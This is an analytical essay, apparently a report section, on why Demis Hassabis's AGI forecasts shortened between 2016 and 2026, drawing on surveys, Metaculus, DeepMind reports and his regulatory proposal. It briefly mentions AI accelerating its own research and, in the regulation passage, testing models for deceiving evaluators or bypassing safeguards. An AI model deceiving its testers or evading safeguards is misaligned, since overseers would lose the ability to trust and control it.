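The blanks in the last column probably mean little, because the source is a newspaper profile, not a technical interview. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome.

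Memory and planning stayed on his lists for a decade, but he asked for more each time. In 2016, a program that could hold a long document in mind would have been a big advance. By 2026 models did that routinely, and he wanted them to remember selectively and permanently. A gap could therefore narrow a lot and still stay on the list, so we can't tell from the lists alone how fast he thought the gaps were closing.

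### Which gaps had narrowed by December 2026?

Reasoning had improved most. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Understanding AI reported the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), and computers have checked every step.

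The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Hassabis predicted in April 2025 that AI would soon solve one of them, and AI did so nineteen months later. This supports his judgement about what AI can do, though "soon" was vague. The proof can't explain his October forecast, which he made a month before it came out.

AI agents had also got better at longer tasks, which is relevant to planning. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents finished 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is fast progress, but these tasks are still far shorter than a four-year degree.

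Consistency still seemed to be a problem. In the same figures, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. Hassabis's complaint is about systems that fail easy problems after solving hard ones, which is not quite the same, since a human specialist would also be uneven across these tasks.

There is less evidence of progress on continual learning and memory. Hassabis called continual learning unsolved in January and still listed both as gaps in April. In the accounts of his October interview, he doesn't announce a solution to either. These are the gaps he expected to need a breakthrough, so they matter more to his AGI date than another proof would.

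### Solving a problem and posing one

Hassabis had already explained why a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't persuade him that AGI had arrived. In an interview with the journal Daedalus, he asked whether an AI could do more than solve a difficult problem and "come up with a beautiful or meaningful conjecture", such as the Riemann hypothesis. He thought coming up with such a conjecture would be much harder than solving a problem. At Davos he said more bluntly that it didn't matter "how many Erdős problems you solve".

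His account of which problems suit AI helps explain the difference. He told James Manyika that he looks for problems with a huge space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective. Proving a theorem has a clear objective because a computer can check the proof, so a system can try and fail millions of times. Nobody has written a program that checks whether a conjecture is interesting, and mathematicians may need decades to find out.

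In January 2026, one of Hassabis's researchers made a similar argument in *LLMs can’t jump* (Zahavy, 2026). Zahavy argued that AI had mastered finding patterns in data and was quickly mastering formal proof, but had no mechanism for *abduction*, the invention of a new explanation. He used general relativity as his case study because Einstein had very little data to find a pattern in.

Solving and posing overlap more than this suggests. A long proof usually needs new definitions and intermediate claims, and choosing a good one is a small act of posing. A system that can do this inside a proof may be closer to proposing its own theories than Hassabis allows. However, Alpöge says he guided the approach himself until near the end, so the Riemann proof doesn't show that an AI could have chosen the direction alone.

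In the Daedalus interview, Hassabis also made a remark that is hard to fit with any of his recent forecasts. He said that "for the next decade or so" scientists should think of AI as a tool, and that conjectures and hypotheses would come from human experts. He thought AI systems might become more like collaborators after that. By his definition, a system that can't supply a good hypothesis isn't an AGI, so the remark, taken literally, puts AGI in about 2036. That is at the far end of the five to ten years he was then giving other audiences, and well beyond the two to three years he gave in October. He may only have wanted to reassure scientists that they would still be needed.

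### From the gaps to a date

Hassabis describes two routes to AGI. One is scaling, or training larger models with more computing power and data. The other is new ideas, and he told Manyika he wouldn't be surprised if AGI still needed a few as important as the transformer or deep reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error method DeepMind's programs used to learn games). He hasn't published a calculation that leads from the abilities AI still lacks to a particular year.

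At Davos he leaned towards the view that AGI would need new ideas, saying that "if you were to push me, I would be in the latter camp". He didn't give odds. He was sure that large models would be part of an AGI, and disagreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who he said saw them as a dead end. He thought the only debate was whether they were "a key component or the only component".

His view of scaling was fairly steady through early 2026. In January he said existing methods had "plenty of headroom". He also said that worries about running out of training data had been partly right, but that developers could get more out of the data they had. In April he said the returns from scaling were "a bit less than they were at the start", which is not a reason to forecast an earlier date.

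The number of breakthroughs matters a great deal. DeepMind first showed its Atari program in 2013, and Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. Suppose, very roughly, that ideas of that size arrive at random once every four years on average, so the rate r is 0.25 a year. The chance of at least one within t years is

1 − e^(−rt)

and the chance of at least two is

1 − e^(−rt)(1 + rt)

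| Years from now | Chance of at least one breakthrough | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53% | 17% |
| 5 | 71% | 36% |
| 10 | 92% | 71% |

If AGI needs one more breakthrough, the median wait is 2.8 years. If it needs two, the median is 6.7 years. These medians happen to fall within the two to three years Hassabis gave in October and the five to ten he gave in January. So he could have moved from the longer forecast to the shorter one by deciding that one of the two breakthroughs had already happened or wasn't needed.

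He has said nothing in public that confirms he reasoned this way. The rate comes from a single gap between two inventions, and new ideas should come faster now, because many more people work on AI than in 2013. But a laboratory also needs time to turn an idea into a working system. Still, the arithmetic shows that "one or two" is much vaguer than it sounds, and that a modest change in his technical views could justify a large change in the date he forecasts.

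In April, 澎湃新闻 reports, he also said that the biggest bottleneck was computing power. A laboratory needs chips to train larger models and to test new ideas, since an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The date of AGI therefore depends partly on money and chip factories. He could have shortened his forecast because he learned that Google would have more chips than he expected, but he hasn't said that this happened.

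### What did he offer in October?

Accounts of the Wall Street Journal interview mention no technical finding behind the new forecast. The closest thing to an argument is in Internetua, where Hassabis compares scientific progress to systems that improve slowly at first and then leap. He was talking about biology, and the comparison gives no basis for predicting when the leap will come.

According to 澎湃新闻, Isomorphic Labs reported in 2026 that its drug-design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of predicting how a protein binds a small molecule. But the system is specialised, and its better predictions don't close any of the gaps on his list.

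He stated his reasons in May: AI agents had become useful, several things had arrived early, and he was more confident in the industry's technical path. These are sensible grounds for a small update. In October, he may have had the same reasons in mind, along with any developments over the summer. He was still chair of Google DeepMind, so he may also have known about unpublished research, but an outsider can't check that.

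### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

If AI systems were making AI research much faster, past progress would be a poor guide to future progress, and suddenly moving an AGI forecast earlier would make sense. Google DeepMind made two statements about this in the autumn of 2026 that are hard to reconcile.

In October, the month of his new forecast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It found that AI was automating some parts of the work but humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to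 more computing power and organisational investment.

On 29 November the Financial Times published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over the laboratory from Hassabis. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026) writes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI now helps researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find faults. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself.

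Both statements could be true, because speeding up one part of a job does little for the rest. Suppose coding takes a quarter of the time in an AI project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes

0.75 + 0.25/10 = 0.775

of the time it took before, so it finishes a little over a fifth sooner. A manager could fairly call that a major factor in a faster release schedule, while a safety team looking for a runaway process could fairly call it insignificant. If computing power is the bottleneck, as Hassabis said in April, faster coding helps even less, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

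Kavukcuoglu's account still conflicts with the October report on Argon. He credited the quality of four models, including Argon, partly to self-improvement, but the report had explained Argon's strong score in other ways. The report is the better evidence because it contains measurements and a safety team had reason to look for acceleration, whereas Kavukcuoglu was talking to a financial newspaper about a run of product launches. But the later models may have benefited more than Argon did, and by then AI could change significantly in six weeks.

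So Hassabis had little reason in October, based on his own laboratory's figures, to expect a sudden speed-up. His date is still consistent with those figures, since steady progress could reach AGI in 2029 if little work remained. He may have shortened his forecast because he had come to think this was the case.

### Knowledge up to 1901, or up to 1911?

An earlier date would mean less if Hassabis had also lowered his standard for what counts as AGI. His clearest statement of that standard is the Einstein test, which reporters have described in different ways.

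In the version Kanchwala reports, an AI learns only what people knew by 1911 and must then derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes Hassabis giving the same years, and Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* traces them to an interview at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore on 17 February 2026. In Daedalus, Hassabis also made general relativity the goal but set the cutoff at 1910. 程 reports a version with a 1901 cutoff, in which the system must produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity, and dates it to February too.

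The 1911 version has the best support, with a direct quotation, a place and a day. The 1901 version probably isn't a misprint, because 1901 comes four years before special relativity, just as 1911 comes four years before general relativity. Hassabis seems to have varied the Einstein example, and 程 may have attached the February date to the wrong version. The difference between 1910 and 1911 hardly matters.

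The choice of theory matters more. By 1901 physicists already had puzzling measurements of the speed of light, and Hendrik Lorentz had worked out much of the mathematics of special relativity. General relativity was the bigger leap. A system with a 1911 cutoff would have special relativity and Einstein's 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same, but few observations to guide it to the final equations. If Hassabis now means the 1911 version, he has chosen the harder theory, although the 1901 version requires several discoveries at once.

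Researchers can't give the test to an existing model, because its training data already includes writing about Einstein. They would have to train a new model on old texts alone, which would provide far less data than today's models learn from. A failure might then show only that the model had too little training data.

Hassabis is also inconsistent about what passing would prove. The Asia Business Daily quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." In Daedalus, he wanted more than one such discovery and a search for flaws. A program that made such a discovery in physics but couldn't write a decent story would meet the first standard but not the second, so the first could be met years earlier.

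### Did the bar rise or fall?

In February 2016, Hassabis told the Observer that the field was decades away from "anything like human-level general intelligence". This is a loose target, since a system could be something like human-level without matching Einstein. Ten years later he forecast that AI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including the best scientists' work, in two to three years. If both statements are read literally, the later target was also harder, so the dates alone understate how far his forecast moved.

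Some people think the looser target has already been met. 程 quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declaring in September 2026 that humanity had entered the age of AGI, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, saying he thought AGI was here now. If they are right about "anything like" human-level intelligence, Hassabis's 2016 forecast was at least about ten years too long.

But he may have had the stricter standard in mind all along. In 2015 he spoke to Dario De Toffoli of "the full thing", and he told Manyika that he had "always" defined AGI as he does now. The definition he gave Hannah Fry in 2022 was looser, though the signs he said he would watch for were not. The dates don't support the suspicion that he makes his standard stricter whenever AI gets close to meeting it, first dismissing games and then proofs. He was already asking for a new theory or a problem of the system's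 own choosing in March 2022, when he thought language models knew nothing, and AI didn't start settling famous conjectures until years later.

His standard for AGI is nonetheless very high. At Davos, Kantrowitz objected that a system able to do everything Hassabis wanted would be a superintelligence. "Of course not," he replied, because individual humans such as Einstein had come up with new theories. That answers the objection for each ability separately, but no single person has matched all of Einstein, Mozart and an Olympic athlete. *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers at his own laboratory, uses a lower standard. According to sensemaker's summary in *After AGI*, it treats AGI as roughly the general cognitive ability of one human.

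Nothing indicates that he had adopted their definition by October, when he still wanted consistency and original ideas across the full range of human thought. But the October accounts describe only cognitive abilities, so he seems to have dropped the athletic skill he included in January, when he said robotics was "still way off". That made his target easier to reach, so he changed his mind less than the drop from 5–10 years to 2–3 years suggests. How much of the drop this explains depends on how long he thinks robots will take, and he gave no separate figure for them.

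## Did ChatGPT, rivalry or the Nobel Prize change what he said?

Hassabis's technical reasons explain a small change in his forecast dates better than a large one, so something other than the science may have influenced them. The obvious candidates are ChatGPT, competition with OpenAI and Anthropic, his Nobel Prize, and his wish to make governments act. We would expect each to shorten his forecasts at different times and in front of different audiences.

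### ChatGPT as evidence and as a threat

In March 2022 Hassabis said AGI could be up to two decades away, and by May 2023 he was saying "maybe within a decade". OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. He could have changed his forecast because he learned something about AI from ChatGPT, or because its release gave Google a commercial reason to sound ambitious.

Hassabis has more or less admitted that ChatGPT changed what he said. In 2022 he doubted that language models knew anything, and at Stanford in 2026 he said their success was his one scientific surprise in fifteen years. According to McDowell's transcript, he hadn't expected a system to learn language just from the internet, without acting in the world through a robot or a simulation. One of his theories is that human testers supply some of the missing contact with reality when they approve or reject a model's answers. Anyone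 who had thought a machine needed a body or a simulated world to get this far had good reason to predict AGI sooner.

ChatGPT itself may not have persuaded him. DeepMind already had a large language model in early 2022, so he didn't need OpenAI to show him what one could do. Stronger later models, such as GPT-4 in March 2023, are more likely to have changed his mind.

But the commercial threat was also real. Google put him in charge of its merged laboratories in April 2023, and he gave the shorter forecast the next month. Bove reports that on the same stage he said DeepMind was concentrating for now on building AI into more products, and that he expected this to change as much as the original iPhone had. The AGI forecast could be read as part of that pitch. He also promised that DeepMind's work on AGI wouldn't endanger civilization anytime soon, which seems slightly odd given his forecast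 that AGI may be a few years away.

Both accounts could explain why he gave a short timeline in spring 2023, so we can't tell from the timing which is right. Other people's forecasts are more useful, because if the evidence had changed, people with no commercial stake in AI should have changed their timelines too.

### Did people with nothing to sell move as far?

The best comparison comes from AI Impacts, a group in Berkeley that surveys AI researchers. In the summer of 2022 it contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It ran a very similar survey in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents drawn from six conferences and journals. Both times it asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply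 than human workers.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% at 2060 in the 2022 survey and at 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date therefore moved thirteen years earlier in about fifteen months, after moving only one year, from 2061 to 2060, over the previous six years.

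The larger sample doesn't seem to explain the jump, because researchers from the added conferences and journals held similar opinions to the rest. The dates are imprecise, though, because they depend heavily on the form of the question. In 2023, people asked to name the year by which they would give even odds put it 17 years away, while people asked for the odds for particular years put it 34 years away. The wording can't account for the change between surveys, because both surveys used both forms and the date also moved significantly among people asked to name a year.

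The researchers' median estimate of the wait fell from 37 years to 24, or by about a third. The far end of Hassabis's range fell from 20 years to ten, or by half. Given how loosely he was speaking, the two changes are roughly the same size. Some of the researchers presumably worked for AI companies, but an earlier year from one respondent out of 2,778 would not have helped sell a product.

The researchers may still have been influenced by the public mood. Between the surveys, two widely publicised letters warned about AI and governments began to discuss regulating it, as Grace and colleagues note. On the 32 narrower tasks that both surveys covered, such as folding laundry, the expected dates moved by only one year on average, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later. Researchers expected most of those tasks fairly soon, so the dates had less room to move. Still, they seem to have changed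 their minds more about the distant goal than about the steps towards it.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, shortened his forecast at least as much as Hassabis did. He left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. On 3 May, the day after Hassabis's forecast, Hinton posted an estimate of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He had no company to promote by then, though people who warn of a danger also have a reason to make it sound near.

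Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions, had already settled on 2030 for AGI five months before ChatGPT appeared, and as a group they had no laboratory, product or 20-year plan. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked what date the site's best forecasters would give for AGI two years later. The 81 people who answered predicted May 2035, but the top forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030.

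| Forecaster | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 50% by 2060 (summer 2022) | 50% by 2047 (October 2023) |
| Hinton | 30 to 50 years away or more | 5 to 20 years away (May 2023) |
| Forecasters on Metaculus | June 2030 (July 2022, top forecasters) | April 2030 (late 2026, all forecasters) |
| Hassabis | by 2032 or 2042 (March 2022) | by 2033 (May 2023) |

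Hassabis may have had a commercial motive for bringing his AGI forecast forward in 2023, but the change can be explained without one, since surveyed researchers and a man who had just resigned from Google did the same. His earlier change, from "decades" in 2016 to "the next decade or two" in March 2022, is harder to explain this way because the surveyed researchers moved their date by only one year in that time. Either he was responding to something most of them had missed, perhaps DeepMind's own results, or he was asked a question that invited an earlier date.

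### Where other forecasters stand now

The surveys above are now out of date, and the newer ones disagree sharply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, just before Hassabis told his Stanford audience that he expected AGI in 2030, give or take a year. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the expert's median year for it was 2050, while superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave 2047.

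Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. To find the year by which the chance is even overall, we need the point where the conditional chance reaches

0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

which lies about halfway between the experts' 50% year, 2050, and their 75% year, 2065. That gives roughly 2057. On the same rough arithmetic, the experts' chance of AGI by 2039 is only 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. Hassabis would be surprised to wait so long.

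Different definitions of AGI don't explain the gap between the panel's forecast and his, because the panel's AGI is in some ways easier to achieve. It has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the human cost, but it doesn't have to produce a new theory of gravity. Requiring most of the panel to agree that AGI exists could add some delay, but probably not 20 years.

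Other forecasters agree with him. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, with about 1,900 forecasters, stood at 15 April 2030 in November or early December 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who took a forecasting survey in 2025 gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, which is nearly Hassabis's definition of AGI. Epoch AI, a research group that helped to analyse the results, says the survey tracks something like the "AI 2027 worldview", in which AI takes over AI research and its abilities surge. People who volunteer for such a survey may well have already expected AGI to arrive soon.

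Recent events favour the group that expects faster progress. The median expert on the 2026 panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the panel had finished answering. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take more than a decade to solve a Millennium Prize problem, and it solved one in three years. Hassabis had judged that better than they did. But a forecaster who is right to expect fast progress can still be wrong about how much work remains, which is probably what most of the disagreement about AGI is over.

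Hassabis's interests can't fully explain why he forecasts AGI near 2030, because plenty of people without those interests give the same date. But he can't claim that experts in general agree with him. People who start a company to build AGI tend to think it can be done soon, so he would probably have given an earlier date than most in any survey, whoever paid him.

### Did competition shorten his forecasts?

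Hassabis mostly gave longer timelines than his rivals, whereas we would expect him to match theirs or give shorter ones if competition had driven his forecasts. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports that Amodei told the conference that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and would do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Hassabis, who appeared with him, gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade, and later that week said that current systems were "nowhere near" it. If he had wanted to excite the investors at Davos, he could have given a shorter timeline without anyone objecting.

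He has also complained about hype for years, and he was complaining about rivals before ChatGPT went on sale. In a TIME profile based on a November 2022 interview, he compared some people in AI to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". Sloan (2024), in *Is AI the new crypto?*, quotes him telling the Financial Times that the money pouring into AI had brought "a whole attendant bunch of hype, and maybe some grifting", which he thought "clouds the science". The Decoder reports that he also complained about venture capitalists funding "crazy ideas" for which the technology didn't exist.

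In October 2024 he told Axios that he would rather AI had "stayed more of a scientific level", and that it might be overhyped in the near term because of ChatGPT's success. At Stanford, he gave his own date for AGI as 2030, with a margin of one year. A few minutes later he said some of his peers' messages might have "ulterior motives", such as raising money. He evidently didn't consider his own forecast hype, presumably because he believed it.

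Google has an interest in these complaints too. If AGI still needs one or two breakthroughs, investors and recruits should prefer a laboratory with a long record of research, which is how Google likes to present itself. If AGI only needs more chips and customers, or has already arrived, OpenAI looks better. Hassabis's caution could therefore serve Google as well as a bold forecast would. Since Google's interests could explain either a long or a short forecast, they don't explain much about why he gave one or the other.

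The timing of his forecasts suggests competition in one period. By August 2026, according to Nolan, Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind its original June target. Noam Shazeer, who helped to lead Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a 27-year veteran, was leaving to start a company. In the note announcing his change of job, Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and praised the unreleased Gemini 4. Researchers who want to build AGI may be more inclined to stay if they think their laboratory is about to build it.

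But in May he had already moved his date earlier, and in July he had told the public that AGI was "a few short years away". The note to staff added nothing to that. It didn't lift Alphabet's shares either; they fell about 5% that day, though investors had plenty of other news to react to. He gave his shortest forecast in October, when he no longer ran the laboratory and had less responsibility for selling its models. Perhaps the new job left him somewhat freer to say what he thought, though he was still Alphabet's chief scientist.

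Competition may also have given him a sincere reason to change his forecast. At Stanford he said chatbots had turned language models into a commercial technology that companies could scale "with engineering and money", which produced the race he now complains about. He thinks the race may have brought AGI forward by about ten years. That belief would justify an earlier forecast whether or not he had a commercial motive, so the timing of the change alone can't show whether he was following his rivals' marketing.

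### The critics who call it hype

Joe Wilkins of the website Futurism makes the charge of salesmanship most directly in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (2025). He describes a familiar sales pitch by technology executives that combines "a confident prediction" with "an arbitrary timetable", and calls Hassabis "a perfect example". Wilkins concedes that Hassabis is "a smart guy" and reports his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI in five to ten years.

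The article's criticism applies better to the genre than to Hassabis. Most of it concerns the claim that people will start to colonize the galaxy in 2030, which Hassabis didn't make in the recorded WIRED interview. A 50% chance over a five-year window is also unusually cautious for a "confident prediction". The charge that his forecast is "arbitrary" is harder to answer, because without a published calculation, an outsider can't check whether five to ten years follows from his list of missing abilities.

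Fortune (2025) reported in March that many academic researchers saw company leaders' claims about imminent AGI as "marketing spin", and noted that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Its examples were Altman, who had written that systems pointing to AGI were "coming into view", and Amodei. Hassabis was forecasting AGI between 2030 and 2035 that month, so the charge applies less to him. It became more relevant in October 2026, when he shortened his forecast to two to three years.

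Journalists who interview Hassabis tend to defend him. Kantrowitz called him "refreshingly measured" in January 2025 and credited him with readily criticising people who exaggerate AI for commercial reasons. The praise is reasonable, but an interviewer who depends on access to executives isn't an ideal judge. The Metaculus forecasts are a better defence, because predicting AGI in 2030 doesn't by itself let the forecasters profit from a rise in Google's share price.

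Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disputes the science rather than Hassabis's motives. Kahn reports that LeCun argued at Davos that large language models succeeded because "language is easy" and would never reach human-level intelligence, since they can't predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. He cited the lack of household robots and fully self-driving cars. If he is right, the usefulness of AI agents in 2026, which Hassabis gave as a reason for confidence, is weak evidence about AGI.

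Hassabis agrees with LeCun that AGI needs a model of how the world behaves, but he thinks researchers can add one to their existing systems, while LeCun thinks they must start again. LeCun also has money at stake. He left Meta in November 2025 to found a company that builds world models, and it benefits if investors believe that everybody else is, as he puts it, "digging the same trench". Both men's forecasts help their employers, so we have to judge the argument on its merits. The objection about robots is weaker now that Hassabis's target seems to cover only cognitive abilities.

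### The Nobel Prize

The Nobel Prize can't explain the change in his forecast in May 2023, because it came seventeen months later. His range didn't get consistently shorter after the prize either. In March 2025 he was saying five to ten years, which is no shorter than what he had said in 2023.

One comparison suggests that his forecast did change around then. The Decoder reports that he gave AGI a 50% chance within ten years, apparently in the same Financial Times interview in which he complained of grifting. If so, he was already quoting odds in the spring of 2024, more than a year before the WIRED interview, and his median was then 2034. By July 2025 he was giving Lex Fridman even odds of AGI by 2030, a year Fridman had suggested. The Nobel Prize came between the two interviews, but so did more than a year of progress in AI. The prize was for predicting protein structures, so it seems an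 unlikely reason for him to bring his AGI forecast forward by four years.

The Nobel Prize could have made Hassabis bolder, because a laureate risks less by being wrong in public. AlphaFold's success might also have strengthened his faith in AI generally, but AlphaFold had solved its problem in 2020, so he knew of that success well before the prize.

The prize clearly changed how others introduced him. Kahn calls him "the Nobel Prize–winning CEO", and even Wilkins mentions the medal while mocking the forecast. Hassabis uses it too, listing "Nobel Laureate" before co-founder and chief executive when he signed his July 2026 essay on AI policy. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes him as a scientist who commands "rare respect across AI's warring camps". As the head of Google's AI laboratory, he would have got meetings with officials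 anyway, but the prize makes it easier for them to treat him as a scientist giving advice rather than an executive asking for favours. His forecasts now reach people who would have ignored the same forecasts in 2023.

### A short forecast in support of regulation

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis called for a new American body to test the most advanced AI models. He writes in the second sentence that AGI is "probably only a few short years away", and the rest of the essay depends to some degree on that urgency.

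He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would provide most of the funding. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of where it was made or whether the public could download it. Laboratories would at first share such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving them or trying to bypass its safeguards.

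Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would revise the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write its own, which the laboratories wouldn't see in advance. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the situation became serious enough. Models below the threshold, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt.

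Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, and told Axios that he had spent months discussing it with the Trump administration, other laboratories and European officials. In June the administration, which had no system for regulating AI models, had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call". Amodei was also asking for a regulator, modelled on the aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models.

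If the lobbying had gone on for months by July, it was probably under way in May, when he started talking about the "foothills of the singularity" and gave 2030 as his date. In May he also told Axios that he was discussing safety measures with other laboratories' leaders, and that this was "a good moment to kind of strike while the iron is hot". He complained that his economist friends still weren't taking AI seriously enough. So he began using stronger language just when he needed officials to hurry, and he admits that some of it was meant to provoke.

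That is good evidence about his vocabulary but weaker evidence about his date. A year earlier, apparently before the campaign began, he had given Fridman even odds of AGI by 2030. The essay doesn't go beyond what he had said at Stanford, although a firm "by 2029" would have made a better headline. The case for the proposal also doesn't depend on AGI being close. He told Axios that within 18 months anyone might be able to download models with dangerous hacking, biological and nuclear abilities. An official who believed only that would have reason enough to want the tests.

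His remarks from 2016 also count against a purely political explanation. He wanted people to prepare for AGI then too, even though he told them it was "decades away". But he was only asking for a debate, which can make sense even when the technology is distant. There would be little reason to set up a regulator within months for a technology expected in 2040. His forecasts and his lobbying probably influence each other, since someone who comes to think AGI is four years away will naturally start lobbying and mention that forecast when he does.

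Google would have something to gain from the body. It would help fund the body, and its researchers would help write the first tests. Developers of downloadable models, who compete with Google by giving their work away, would face the same tests with smaller budgets. But Google would also have to hand over its best models before release and might one day have to slow down. The company also does not seem to have scripted Hassabis's urgency. At Stanford, Jonathan Levin said that he understood Google's press team "might not have been so thrilled" with the singularity line. Hassabis responded by explaining why he had chosen the word.

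### Did different audiences get different dates?

Hassabis gave different forecasts to different audiences within the same few weeks. In early 2025 he told a technology podcast that AGI was three to five years away, and told reporters at an event where Google was courting British businesses that it was five to ten. If he had been using AGI to sell Google's services, he would have given the shorter forecast at the business event. At Davos a year later, he gave a 50% chance of AGI "within the decade" when speaking beside Amodei, and told Kantrowitz it was five to ten years away. These forecasts are consistent if "within the decade" meant within ten years. If it meant by 2030, he was giving a general audience the later half of his forecast, as he had in the summer of 2025.

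The kind of audience doesn't predict Hassabis's timeline very well. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that AGI was three to five years away, and in January 2026 he told him, and much the same listeners, that it was five to ten. The view he is arguing against seems to matter more. In the second interview, he was rejecting Altman's suggestion that AGI had already gone by, and in 2016 he was calming people who feared killer robots. He gives longer timelines when he wants people to stop exaggerating and shorter ones when he wants them to start preparing, as at Stanford.

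He may not be doing this on purpose. Grace and colleagues found that changing the form of the question was enough to double researchers' median estimate of the time left until AGI, and those researchers had no audience. Some interviewers ask Hassabis how likely AGI is by a given year, and others ask him which year it will arrive. Even if he answers honestly, we should expect these different questions to produce forecasts about three or four years apart in the same season. That difference is much too small to explain his change from "decades" to "two to three years".
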